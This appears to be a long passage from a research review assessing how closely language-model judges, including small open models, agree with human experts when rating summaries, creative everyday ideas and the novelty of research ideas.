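The counterspeech study tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six families. The smaller models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, except the smaller Mixtral model, which had 47 billion. When the models scored replies one at a time, the larger model agreed better with the experts in 32 of 72 comparisons and worse in 20, and the other 20 were tied. This difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.064). The larger model did better in 46 of 72 comparisons on pairs of replies to the same post, and in 59 of 72 on pairs of replies to different posts. Both of these results were statistically significant. The 72 comparisons reuse the same models and replies, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty.

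The gains from size were also small. For coherence, with the plain prompt and pairs answering the same post, average kappa with the experts was 0.16 for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, 0.17 for the middle group and 0.21 for models of 70 billion or more. A tenfold increase in size raised kappa by 0.05, which few users would notice, and the large models still agreed poorly with the experts.

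The choice of model family often matters more than size. Among the 7- and 8-billion-parameter judges on SummEval, the correlation with experts ranged from 0.29 for LLaMA-3.1 to 0.45 for Qwen3. Among the 3- to 4-billion-parameter judges, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.43. On the coherence of single counterspeech replies, with the plain prompt, Qwen2.5-7B had a weighted kappa of 0.16, while Llama 3.3 70B, with ten times the parameters, had 0.00.

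Newer models tend to do better at the same size. Qwen3 beat Qwen2.5 on SummEval by 0.07 to 0.13 at each of three similar sizes. Reasoning may explain part of that gain, since Laddha and colleagues ran Qwen3 in a mode that works through the problem at length before answering, which Qwen2.5 lacks. In Cao and colleagues' results, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters matched 71.6% of the labels, compared with 67.2% for Gemma 3 with 27 billion. Qwen3.5-9B matched 66.7%, slightly more than an older 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and about the same as Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters in total. Most of the small judges that researchers have compared with people, including those in Tiwari's study, date from 2024 or 2025. A current model of the same size would probably agree somewhat better with human raters, but this would need testing on the texts in question.

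Reasoning training slightly reduced the Phi-4 models' agreement with people at both sizes. This family offers the cleanest test, because Phi-4-Reasoning is Phi-4 with further training to work through a problem before it answers. Phi-4 had a correlation of 0.52 with SummEval's experts, and its two reasoning versions had 0.48 and 0.49. Phi-4-mini's correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.33 with reasoning training. In the answer-checking tests, Laddha and colleagues also compared a quick verdict of at most ten tokens with one of up to 8,192 tokens from the same model. The quick verdict was more accurate on mathematics for 8 of 13 models, and the long one was more accurate on general reasoning for 8 of 13. They didn't run that comparison against human scores, so it's still unclear whether a given small judge should reason before it scores an idea.

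The reasoning models did far better on a second test, in which large models supplied the reference scores instead of people. Laddha and colleagues had the same 16 judges score 80 conversations from MT-Bench and compared their scores with those of GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B. Phi-4-Reasoning came first with a correlation of 0.57, and Phi-4, the judge closest to people on summaries, came ninth with 0.21. The two tests also used different tasks, so the reversal doesn't prove that the large models' standards differ from people's. But the MT-Bench figures measure agreement with large models, so they cannot support a claim about agreement with people.

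Small judges, like the large ones in Mukherjee and colleagues' study, can agree with each other more than with people. Tiwari's two judges correlated at 0.53 with each other, but at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the human mean. In the counterspeech study, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger OLMo 2 32B had a kappa of 0.66 with each other on the coherence of paired replies, while neither exceeded 0.22 with the experts under the same prompt. Combining small judges gained little even on answer checking, where the best panel of three beat Phi-4 alone by 0.06 percentage points.

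### Research ideas and three experts

*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges on proposals for AI research, which are closer than summaries or counterspeech to the ideas that many researchers want to score. Three experts scored 72 ideas from 12 research areas, without knowing which system had produced them, on contribution, importance, soundness, proposal quality and two kinds of novelty. Conceptual novelty is whether the idea opens up a new way of thinking, and literature novelty is what its mechanism adds to published work.

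Across the six qualities, Qwen3.8-27B's ratings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra. The experts' ratings correlated at 0.57 with each other. The other three judges scored between Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6 Astra, in the same order as their strength at generating ideas.

Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-6 Astra's ratings match the experts' roughly as closely as one expert's ratings match another's. Whether this holds depends on how they made the comparison. They correlated each judge with "the human scores". If this means the average of all three experts, the judges had an advantage over a comparison between individual experts, because averaging reduces noise. By the Spearman–Brown reasoning, a fourth expert as noisy as the other three would correlate with that average at about 0.67, compared with 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.43 for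 Qwen3.8-27B. A perfect judge would reach about 0.89, so Qwen3.8-27B's correlation would be a little under half the maximum. If they instead compared each judge with one expert at a time and averaged the results, GPT-6 Astra did match an expert.

With 72 ideas, the margin of error for a single correlation is around 0.2, though it is probably smaller for the average of six correlations. All the ideas came from systems that ran on GPT-6 Astra. A general bias toward its own output would raise all the scores GPT-6 Astra gave together and leave the correlation unchanged, but the experiment did not test how any of the judges would score a mix of human and machine ideas.

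Liu and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra agreed with experts as closely as they agreed with each other on both kinds of novelty and every other quality except soundness. This result doesn't carry over to small judges. Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model, averaged well below the experts' agreement with each other, even though it has almost twice the 14-billion-parameter limit for a small model. A smaller model from the same generation would probably score no higher than 0.43 overall. Its agreement on novelty could be higher or lower than that average, since the counterspeech judges agreed moderately with experts on one quality and not at all on another.

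## Judging the novelty of short everyday ideas

### Novel compared with what?

An expert can judge the novelty of a research proposal by comparing it with published work, but it is less clear what to compare a new use for a brick with. The same answer can score very differently depending on whether the rater compares it with their own experience, the other answers in the sample or the published record.

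Suppose 109 people list uses for a brick, and two of them write "crush it to make waterproof plaster". A rater who has never heard of this might give it 5 out of 5. The rule that Bangash, Veera and colleagues used in *MUSESCORER* (2025) instead scores an idea by how many participants had it. An idea gets 3 points if at most 1% had it, 2 points if at most 3% did, 1 point if at most 10% did, and 0 points if more did. Two people in 109 is 1.8%, so the plaster gets 2 points out of 3. If the participants were builders, twenty of them might think of it, and it would get 0. The idea isn't novel at all compared with everything published, since Roman builders made waterproof plaster with crushed brick.

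Human raters probably mix these standards. Someone who reads five hundred answers about bricks will start from their own experience, then notice that many people suggest a doorstop and mark that idea down. A pointwise judge can make that comparison only if the researcher puts the other answers in the prompt. Otherwise, its score can depend only on how ordinary an answer looks given its training text, a standard closest to the published record. A judge and a person can therefore disagree without either judging badly.

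### GPT-4's record on short answers

*How LLMs See Creativity* (Orwig and Beaty, 2026) reviews earlier tests, mostly of GPT-4, a large closed model from 2023. GPT-4's scores for Alternative Uses answers correlated with human ratings at 0.53 with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and at 0.66 with a few human-rated answers included (few-shot). For German answers, zero-shot correlations averaged about 0.55. On a creative problem-solving task, few-shot correlations with human originality ratings ranged from 0.11 to 0.66. *Assessing novelty, feasibility and value of creative ideas with an unsupervised approach* found that examples helped little when GPT-4 scored 1,710 Japanese answers.

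The German figure comes from by far the largest of these tests. In *Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models*, Saretzki, Knopf and colleagues (2025) pooled about 49,000 answers for 15 objects from eight studies. At least two trained people had rated each answer on a five-point scale. The raters' instructions generally defined a creative answer as both novel and effective, as did GPT-4's prompt, so the 0.55 reflects effectiveness as well as novelty.

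GPT-4's correlation varied widely around the average. It was 0.34 in one study and 0.70 in another, and for single objects it ranged from 0.20 for car tyres to 0.84 for a pen. Saretzki and colleagues estimate that a new study would probably find a correlation between 0.32 and 0.79, so researchers can't assume the average will apply to their own data. They suggest that agreement is easier for objects that draw a wider spread of answers or more plainly dull ones.

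Noise in the human ratings explains only part of the shortfall. The reliability of the human averages ranged from 0.79 to 0.90 across the studies, which limits a model's correlation with them to between 0.89 and 0.95. GPT-4 reached roughly 60% of that maximum. Saretzki and colleagues also treated GPT-4 as one more rater in the five studies with three or more human raters, and correlated each rater's scores with the total. GPT-4 averaged 0.74, the same as the human raters, and Saretzki and colleagues conclude that a model can replace one rater but not necessarily the whole panel. This comparison may favor GPT-4, because the total seems to have included other models' scores. GPT-4 correlated at 0.73 with OCSAI, a version of GPT-4o mini with extra training on human ratings, but only at 0.55 with people.

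A small judge also has to outperform semantic distance, a much older method that needs no judge. It measures how far apart the object and the answer are in a numerical map of word meanings, which software builds from the words that tend to occur together. In earlier data, semantic distance correlated with human creativity ratings at 0.41 for German answers and 0.52 for English ones. GPT-4 rated different answers, so the comparison with it is loose, but a small judge with a correlation of 0.45 on German answers would have been only slightly better than semantic distance.

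Cheaper models have since done at least as well as GPT-4. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?* (2025), the originality ratings of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku had correlations of 0.60 and 0.67 with human ratings when the models were given no examples, and higher correlations when they were given rated examples. Both models are closed, and their developers haven't published their sizes.

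The closest result for an open model comes from *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026), in which Qwen3.6-27B scored Alternative Uses answers for originality, utility and surprise. Its Spearman correlations with the mean of two human raters were between 0.57 and 0.64, and the highest was for originality. The model has 27 billion parameters, about twice the limit for a small open model. On news summaries, Qwen3's correlation fell by only 0.06 between the 14-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions. If size matters as little for Alternative Uses answers, a current small model might reach about 0.5 on originality, but that is an inference from a different task.

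### Six newer models, tested on pictures

Orwig and Beaty's own experiment used pictures instead of text. One set contained 992 images that the image generator DALL-E 3 made from participants' short sets of words. Three trained raters scored these for creativity from 1 to 5. The other set contained 1,500 sketches that people made by completing a partial shape, with ratings from a pool of about 50 trained raters. The models scored every picture zero-shot. For the sketches, they were instructed to focus on the originality of the idea, not artistic quality.

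| Model | Correlation with people, AI-generated images | Correlation with people, sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| GLM-5v Turbo | 0.57 | 0.49 |

None of the six is both small and open. Gemma 4 31B comes nearest, with open weights but more than twice 14 billion parameters.

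On the AI-generated images, the better models did well given the noise in the human scores. The raters' intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.66. If that figure is for the average of the three raters, noise limits a model's expected correlation with the human scores to 0.81, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 84% of that limit. If it is for a single rater, the limit is 0.92 and Gemini 3 Flash reached 74% of it.

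The sketch results are less impressive when compared with a simple measure of how much each person drew. Orwig and Beaty also calculated the share of each picture's pixels that lie on an edge, a crude proxy for the amount of drawing. On the sketches, this share correlated at 0.64 with the human ratings. Only Gemini 3 Flash had a higher correlation, and GPT-5.4 Mini's was 0.29, less than half as high. The models still captured more than the amount of drawing, since their correlations with the human ratings stayed between 0.17 and 0.56 after adjusting for it.

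The models rated the images higher than people did, and the sketches lower. People gave the images an average of 2.39, while the models' averages ranged from 2.67 to 3.63. For the sketches, people averaged 2.95 and the models between 1.79 and 2.19. Orwig and Beaty suspect that the models give higher scores to polished work and lower scores to simple line drawings. The two sets also had different raters and different prompts, so the cause is uncertain. A correction based on one kind of material could make the scores less accurate on another.

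Three of the models scored everything again with reasoning switched on. Their correlations changed by −0.075 to +0.012, so reasoning made no useful difference to two models and made the third slightly worse. Reasoning had a similar effect on the Phi-4 judges when they scored summaries.

### Agreement with an answer key

Results on the Alternative Uses Task can look much better than these when no people are involved. For *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues (2024) had four closed models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) write uses for a fork, a wallet, soap, a cotton swab and a paperclip. Each model wrote five common uses, five creative ones and five "highly creative" ones for each object. To get the highly creative uses, they gave the models a long prompt and four rounds of criticism, starting with "Really?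 Is this the best you can do?"

The same four models then judged all 60 uses for each object, either scoring them from 1 to 5 or ranking them. They saw the uses either in one list or in five lists of 12. The models' Spearman correlations with one another averaged above 0.7. Their correlations with a prepared answer set were at least 0.77 in every set-up and reached 0.97 in one.

No person rated any of these uses. The answer set is based on the assumption that the highly creative prompt produced more creative uses than the creative prompt, which produced more creative uses than the common one. The support for that assumption came from an earlier paper in which a language model did the evaluating. Both the long generation prompt and the judging prompts define "more creative" as unexpected and also feasible, so the judges were partly checking whether a text followed an instruction they had also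 received.

The averaging makes the test easier still. Al Rabeyah and colleagues averaged the judgements of each set of five uses from the same model and prompt, which left 12 averages per object to compare with the answer set. Errors about single uses mostly cancel out in such averages. Suppose a judge's scores for single uses correlated at only 0.50 with the intended level, and its errors were independent. Averages of five would then correlate at

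$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75/5}} = 0.79$$

So a mediocre judge of single uses could produce results in the reported range. The experiment does show that these models can tell "apply makeup" from "soundproofing model train wheels" as uses for a cotton swab. Agreeing with people about which of two odd uses is more original is much harder. The correlations among the four models don't show that they can do this, because models can agree with each other more than with people, as GPT-4 did with OCSAI.

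### Counting how many people had the idea

If novelty means rarity within the sample, researchers can count how many participants had each idea instead of asking raters to rate novelty. They must first decide which answers are the same idea in different words, such as "hold papers down" and "use as a paperweight" for a brick. In MuseScorer, Bangash and colleagues use a language model to make that decision.

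The software takes one answer at a time and finds the ten existing groups closest to it in meaning. The model then judges whether the answer rephrases any of the ten. If so, the answer joins that group, and if not, it starts a new one. Once every answer has a group, an idea that $m$ of the $N$ participants had can be scored as $1 - m/N$, as $1/m$, or as 1 if nobody else had it and 0 otherwise. Bangash and colleagues got their most robust results from the 1%, 3% and 10% thresholds. A participant's score for an object is the average score of their ideas for it, and their total is the sum of these averages across objects.

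The test of the grouping used 5,703 answers about five objects from 109 participants, which two trained research assistants had grouped by hand. The table gives adjusted mutual information, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and around 0 when they overlap only by chance, and the Pearson correlation between the participants' final scores. The model sizes and the second assistant's results come from an earlier paper on the same system, *MUSERAG* (Bangash, Veera and colleagues, 2025).

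| Who or what did the grouping | Grouping agreement with assistant 1 | Grouping agreement with assistant 2 | Score correlation with assistant 1 | Score correlation with assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other assistant | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, giving a reason | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 32B, giving a reason | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Phi-4 14B, giving a reason | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
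| Phi-4 14B, no reason | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Standard clustering, no language model | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Because Phi-4 is a small open model, this is the most direct evidence on how well a judge of that size handles short ideas. Its groupings of answers matched the assistants' somewhat less closely than the assistants' matched each other, but far more closely than standard clustering's did. When it gave no reasons, its participant scores followed each assistant's about as closely as the assistants' scores followed each other. Participant scores are an easy test, though, because each participant gave about 50 answers and many grouping mistakes average out. Even the scores from clustering reached 0.73 with the first assistant's. The figures don't show how well Phi-4 would judge the rarity of a single idea.

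Llama 3.3's scores also differed in level from the first assistant's, by an average of 1.42 points on a scale with a maximum of 15. The likely cause is that Llama made more groups, 465 per object against the assistant's 400, and smaller groups make ideas look rarer. The average difference always lies inside the "limits of agreement", because these are the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. Its position there is therefore not evidence of agreement, although Bangash and colleagues find it reassuring. The two assistants differed far more in the number of groups they made, as the second made only 231 per object.

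An early version of MuseScorer also used the model for searching and record-keeping. This was brittle, especially with small models such as Phi-4, so Bangash and colleagues moved those tasks to ordinary software. A researcher using a small model as a judge could do the same and ask the model one narrow question at a time.

Rarity differs from what human raters call originality. In four other sets of Alternative Uses answers, Bangash and colleagues correlated participants' rarity scores with their average human ratings. The correlations were 0.77, 0.54 and 0.42 in the three sets rated for creative quality, and 0.42 in the fourth, which was rated for originality. A nonsensical answer is rare, and so is a dull one that nobody else bothered to write down. Counting is a good way to measure how unusual an idea was in this group of people, but it won't reproduce a panel's ratings.

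### How one benchmark chose its judges

*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests language models on eight creative tasks and uses LLM judges for five. For each quality being judged, Hou, Zhang and colleagues first tried Qwen2.5-72B, because its weights are open. If it failed a test against human annotators, they tried GPT-4.1, then the average of the two models' scores, and finally the judge from the task's original paper.

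In the Alternative Annotator Test, several people score the same items. The researcher leaves one person out and checks whether the model's scores or that person's scores are closer to those of the remaining people, with a small margin in the model's favour. The researcher repeats this for each person, and the model passes if it wins more than half of the comparisons.

For the Alternative Uses Task, three researchers rated the novelty of 88 uses for 20 objects from 1 to 5, with instructions to ignore whether each use would work. The interface showed them examples with expert ratings, such as using a bottle to "contain liquid" (1.0) or as a rocket launcher (3.0). The three agreed well, with a weighted kappa of 0.65, though the shared examples may have raised their agreement. GPT-4.1 passed the test and was then used as the judge.

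Qwen2.5-72B therefore failed under Hou and colleagues' rule. That is a bad sign for small judges, since it has at least five times as many parameters as any of them. But Qwen2.5-72B dates from 2024, and the newer Qwen3.6-27B did well, which suggests that the failure may have more to do with the model's age than its size.

GPT-4.1's pass is also weaker evidence than a high correlation would be. With three annotators, the model needs to win only two comparisons, each with an allowance of 0.15 in its favour. A pass means the model is roughly as good as one more researcher, but doesn't show how close it comes to the ceiling.

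Hou and colleagues also dropped any quality on which the human raters disagreed too much, with a kappa of 0.4 or less. For this reason they dropped originality in a version of the Torrance tests, which ask open questions such as what would happen if humans lost the ability to sleep. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it means that the judges were tested only on qualities on which people agree.

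### Are short ideas the easiest case?

A small model can probably judge short everyday ideas better than longer ones. It has little to keep track of in an answer of a few words. The ordinary uses of a brick are common in any large body of text, so even a small model has probably learned them, whereas judging a research idea takes knowledge of a specialised literature. People also agree unusually well about short answers. In the study of stimulus ambiguity, the ceiling for four raters' Alternative Uses scores was about 0.96.

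*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found only weak correlations between LLM judges' and people's ratings of the creativity of problem solutions and stories. On Alternative Uses answers, Qwen3.6-27B's ratings had correlations of 0.57 to 0.64 with human ratings. Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model of the same size, had an average correlation of 0.43 with three experts on research proposals, but the raters, the prompts and the qualities being rated all differed between the two comparisons.

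In CreativityPrism, by contrast, Qwen2.5-72B passed the test on three kinds of originality in short stories but failed on Alternative Uses answers by Hou and colleagues' rule. The story test was easier because its questions needed only a yes or no and the margin in the model's favour was larger, at 0.20.

A direct test would give the same small open models, with the same prompt, a set of short answers and a set of longer ideas. At least three people would rate each item independently, and both people and models would judge against the same stated comparison set. The researcher would then divide each correlation by its ceiling. With about 400 items of each kind, the difference between two correlations near 0.5 or 0.6 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.1. The researcher should report results for single answers, separately for each object, alongside results for semantic distance and answer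 length, because a model that only matches those measures isn't worth running. The four sets of rated answers that Bangash and colleagues used are public, and each has between 1,800 and 3,500 answers with scores from three or four people, so the half of the test on short ideas would need little more than computing time.

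## Judging the novelty of research ideas

A judge can recognise that a proposed training method repeats a paper from two years ago only if it learned the relevant literature in training or finds it in its prompt. Both are probably harder for a small model, because it stores less specialised knowledge and the prompt can be long. One benchmark supplies about 25 related papers per idea, and 25 abstracts run to roughly 5,000 words.

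Most tests on research ideas have used large closed models, so they don't measure how well a small open model would do. A small model will probably fail where a large one of the same generation fails even when given the relevant papers, and it may also fail where the large one succeeds. The direct evidence on small models comes from one prompted judge with 8 billion parameters and three models with 8 or 14 billion that were trained specifically to score texts.

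### Scores bunched in the middle

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) introduces RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 machine learning ideas with novelty scores from 1 to 5. The ideas come from papers submitted to the 2022 and 2023 editions of ICLR, a large machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. About three reviewers had scored each paper's technical and empirical novelty. Schopf and Färber dropped any paper whose scores differed by more than one point, averaged the scores for the rest and sorted the averages into five bands. GPT-OSS-120B condensed each paper into a problem, an objective and an approach. The judge sees this summary, a rubric, and the titles and abstracts of about 25 papers that the original paper cited, so it doesn't need to know the literature.

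Schopf and Färber's main statistic is macro-F1, which counts only exact matches. For a given score, say 4, precision is the share of the judge's 4s that the reviewers' score confirms, and recall is the share of the reviewers' 4s that the judge finds. F1 combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for each of the five scores, so a rare score counts as much as a common one. A perfect judge gets 100. The last three rows of the table show what a judge would get on the 277 test ideas without reading them.

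| Judge | Weights | Macro-F1 | F1 for score 3 | F1 for score 4 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | open | 14.6 | 26.2 | 41.3 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | open | 9.5 | 2.2 | 45.0 | 1.04 |
| Llama-4-Scout | open | 13.0 | 17.1 | 42.7 | 1.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | open | 14.6 | 30.1 | 40.7 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 12.3 | 16.1 | 45.6 | 0.99 |
| o3 | closed | 16.2 | 35.6 | 39.7 | 0.93 |
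| GPT-5 | closed | 17.2 | 32.2 | 37.3 | 0.93 |
| Always answering 3 | | 9.6 | 47.8 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Always answering 4 | | 9.1 | 0 | 45.3 | 1.03 |
| Guessing at random | | 18.5 | 24.4 | 23.8 | 1.44 |

Random guessing gets a higher macro-F1 than any of the models, and always answering 3 gives a smaller error. The models gave mostly 3s and 4s, and Llama-3.3-70B's results are almost the same as always answering 4 would give. An average error of about one point is easy to reach when 61% of the ideas have a human score of 3 or 4, though Schopf and Färber call the errors relatively low.

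The models may still have some ability to judge novelty despite these results. Macro-F1 favors judges that use all five scores and the error favors those that stay near the middle, but neither measures whether a judge ranks ideas correctly. Schopf and Färber report no correlations, so the ideas that got a 4 may have been more novel on average than those that got a 3.

The labels may also account for some of the errors. No model correctly gave a 1, which the rubric reserves for ideas whose every aspect already exists in prior work. But the reviewers never saw this rubric, and a paper got a 1 if its average score fell in the lowest band. That could happen even if no reviewer thought everything in the paper was old. Only 15 test ideas had this label.

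Llama-3.1-8B, the only small open model of the seven, matched GPT-OSS-120B on macro-F1 and did better than Llama-3.3-70B. Its written reasons were much better than its scores. In a check by GPT-4.1, the reasons covered 86% of the points about prior work in the reviewers' justifications, and only about 4% of the points they made about prior work lacked support in the papers supplied. A sensible explanation from a small judge is therefore no reason to trust its score. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found the same tendency to rate ideas as medium novelty on this benchmark and reduced it by reading the model's internal states.

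The scores bunched together in other fields too. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists with recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that language models had proposed from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The 5,259 scientists who gave usable answers supplied 25,139 sets of ratings, each scoring a hypothesis from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and the scientist's willingness to pursue it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, an OpenAI model that searches the web, then rated the hypotheses with the same rubric. The correlation between a model's ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35 on any of the four scales.

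The judges put nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ones low scores. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

Bunching is a particular problem when a researcher uses separate scores to choose between two ideas, because many pairs end up tied. Bao and colleagues converted the ratings into choices between hypotheses that the same scientist had rated, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the scientist on only 30% of the novelty comparisons. Ties may explain why this is below the 50% expected from guessing, since a judge that tied on 40% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would also get 30%. When Bao and colleagues asked directly which hypothesis was more novel, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the scientist 53% of the time, DeepSeek R1 55% and o4-mini Deep Research 61%. With a local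 model, averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, would also break most ties, though Bao and colleagues didn't try it.

They did test small open reward models, which are trained to score texts by how much people will prefer them and so need no rubric or prompt. Two leading reward models with 8 billion parameters, built on Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, picked the more novel hypothesis in 49% and 51% of pairs, no better than chance. But a Qwen3-14B that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings got 62% to 63% in each of the four fields. A model of that size can evidently learn something about what scientists find novel, so the 8-billion-parameter models may have failed because they were trained on other preferences.

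### One sentence in the prompt

A judge's verdict on novelty can also depend on prompt details that most researchers would think harmless. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) changed one feature of the set-up at a time while keeping the ideas the same.

The labels came from ICLR 2026 reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted every passage in which a reviewer affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. A paper counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, the conference accepted it, and its average rating was in the top tenth for its research area. A paper counted as less novel if all of these conditions were reversed. These rules left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. A PhD student classified 50 of the extracted passages without seeing the model's classifications, and matched them on 47.

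A second set paired the 154 novel papers with 154 ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in one attempt, given only the name of a research area. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that the machine-written idea was always less novel. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs, including 25 that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong, without knowing where the ideas came from. The professor chose the human idea in all 30.

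Sternlicht and colleagues used six closed models as judges, three from the Claude family (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) and three from the GPT family (5.1, 5.2 and 5.4). They removed the experimental results from the abstracts the judges read. In the pointwise set-up, each judge decided three times whether an idea was novel enough for a top conference, and the majority decision counted. In the pairwise set-up, each judge chose the more novel of two ideas from the same area, three times in each order. An even split counted as an error.

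With the standard prompt, the pointwise judges did moderately well on the human papers. Their macro-F1, averaged here over only two classes, ranged from 60.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 80.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. Guessing would score about 50.

One pairwise prompt stated that reviewers at a top AI conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked the judge which was which. Another asked only which idea was novel, without mentioning reviewers. On pairs that included a machine-written idea, switching between these prompts changed GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points and its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. The second figure doesn't depend on the labels, and at least one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong.

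Arguably, the judge gives its own view under the standard prompt but predicts what reviewers thought when the prompt mentions them. The sentence about reviewers was untrue of the machine-written ideas, which no reviewer had seen, yet it improved every judge's accuracy on those pairs compared with the standard prompt. Perhaps the models can predict what reviewers praise but apply a different standard when the prompt doesn't mention reviewers. Sternlicht and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

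Without the sentence, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell below 50%, but that may not be worse than chance. A judge that flipped a coin in each of the six runs would tie on 31% of pairs and be right on 34%. Some of the changed verdicts may also have moved to or from a tie.

Which judge a change would affect was hard to predict. On pairs of human papers, the same edit shifted Claude Opus 4.6's results by 21 points and GPT-5.4's by about 7. GPT-5.4 therefore looked steadier on published papers, but it failed on machine-written ideas. In the pointwise set-up, removing a warning against rewarding trivial combinations of known methods raised GPT-5.4's macro-F1 on human papers by 10.0 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 6.7.

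These effects are large enough to change a study's conclusions. Researchers often use an LLM judge to decide which of two systems generates more novel ideas. When Sternlicht and colleagues used one to compare a stronger and a weaker model from the same family, changing the prompt altered between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average. The share of pairs won by the stronger model moved by as much as 29 percentage points.

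None of the six judges was a small open model, so we can only infer that a small judge would be at least as unstable. Nothing in the study suggests it would be more stable. Anyone using a small judge could check this without human ratings by having it judge the same ideas under two or three reasonable prompt wordings and counting how many verdicts change.

### Why more literature and longer reasoning help so little

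Sternlicht and colleagues added five abstracts of related work to the judge's prompt, found by searching for the idea's main contributions. This improved only some judges, by at most 16 points, which suggests that missing information about earlier work is not their main problem. On pointwise judgements of human papers, the abstracts raised macro-F1 by about 6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 and made no significant difference for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2.

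They then read ten cases in which the added papers had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, the judge had correctly called a combination of two concepts novel, but when given a paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. In another, it had correctly described an idea as a broad mixture of known components, but then called it novel because none of the five papers contained the whole mixture. Ten cases can't show how common these mistakes are, but they do show that even with the papers in hand, a judge must still decide how much an idea has to differ from them to count as novel.

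A better search didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with no limit on web searches, got a macro-F1 of 78 on the set with machine-written ideas. Claude Opus 4.6, given the five abstracts, scored 11 points higher at a tenth of the cost. Two programs built to check novelty, each with its own literature search, scored 8 to 29 points lower than the cheapest simple prompt.

Longer reasoning made little difference either. Reducing the models' reasoning effort from high to low usually had no clear effect and lowered scores by at most 7 points, though it raised GPT-5.4's pointwise macro-F1 on human papers by 6.0 points. Long reasoning is slow on a personal computer, and these results suggest that it may not be worth the wait for someone using a small model as a judge. But a small model has less knowledge to draw on than a large one when it answers quickly, so it could depend more on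 reasoning or on the papers supplied.

### Research questions and two experts

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) studied research questions, which are simpler to judge than full proposals because they contain no method. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, has 1,434 questions that language models reconstructed from 746 published computer science papers. Other models read the background papers and wrote five questions of their own for each case. Two large models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the questions on non-obviousness and other qualities.

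In 50 cases, two experts in the field also compared the published paper's question with GPT-5.5's best one, without knowing which was which. They agreed with each other on 60% of the cases and with the models on between 22% and 40%.

The experts and the models had almost opposite overall preferences. The experts found the published question less obvious in 78% and 56% of cases, compared with 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Two raters with opposite overall preferences will rarely agree, whatever they think of individual questions. The published counts of wins, losses and ties are enough to calculate the agreement expected by chance and, from that, Cohen's kappa.

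| Pair of raters | Agreement | Expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 60% | 49% | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and expert 1 | 22% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and expert 2 | 40% | 36% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and expert 1 | 28% | 24% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro and expert 2 | 34% | 32% | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 47% | 0.09 |

The models agreed with the experts barely more than chance would predict, but the experts didn't agree much with each other either. With 50 cases, a kappa of 0.21 has a margin of error of nearly 0.3, so the data can't establish that the experts shared a standard for judging individual questions that the models lacked. The data do clearly show that both experts leaned towards the published questions, while both models leaned away from them.

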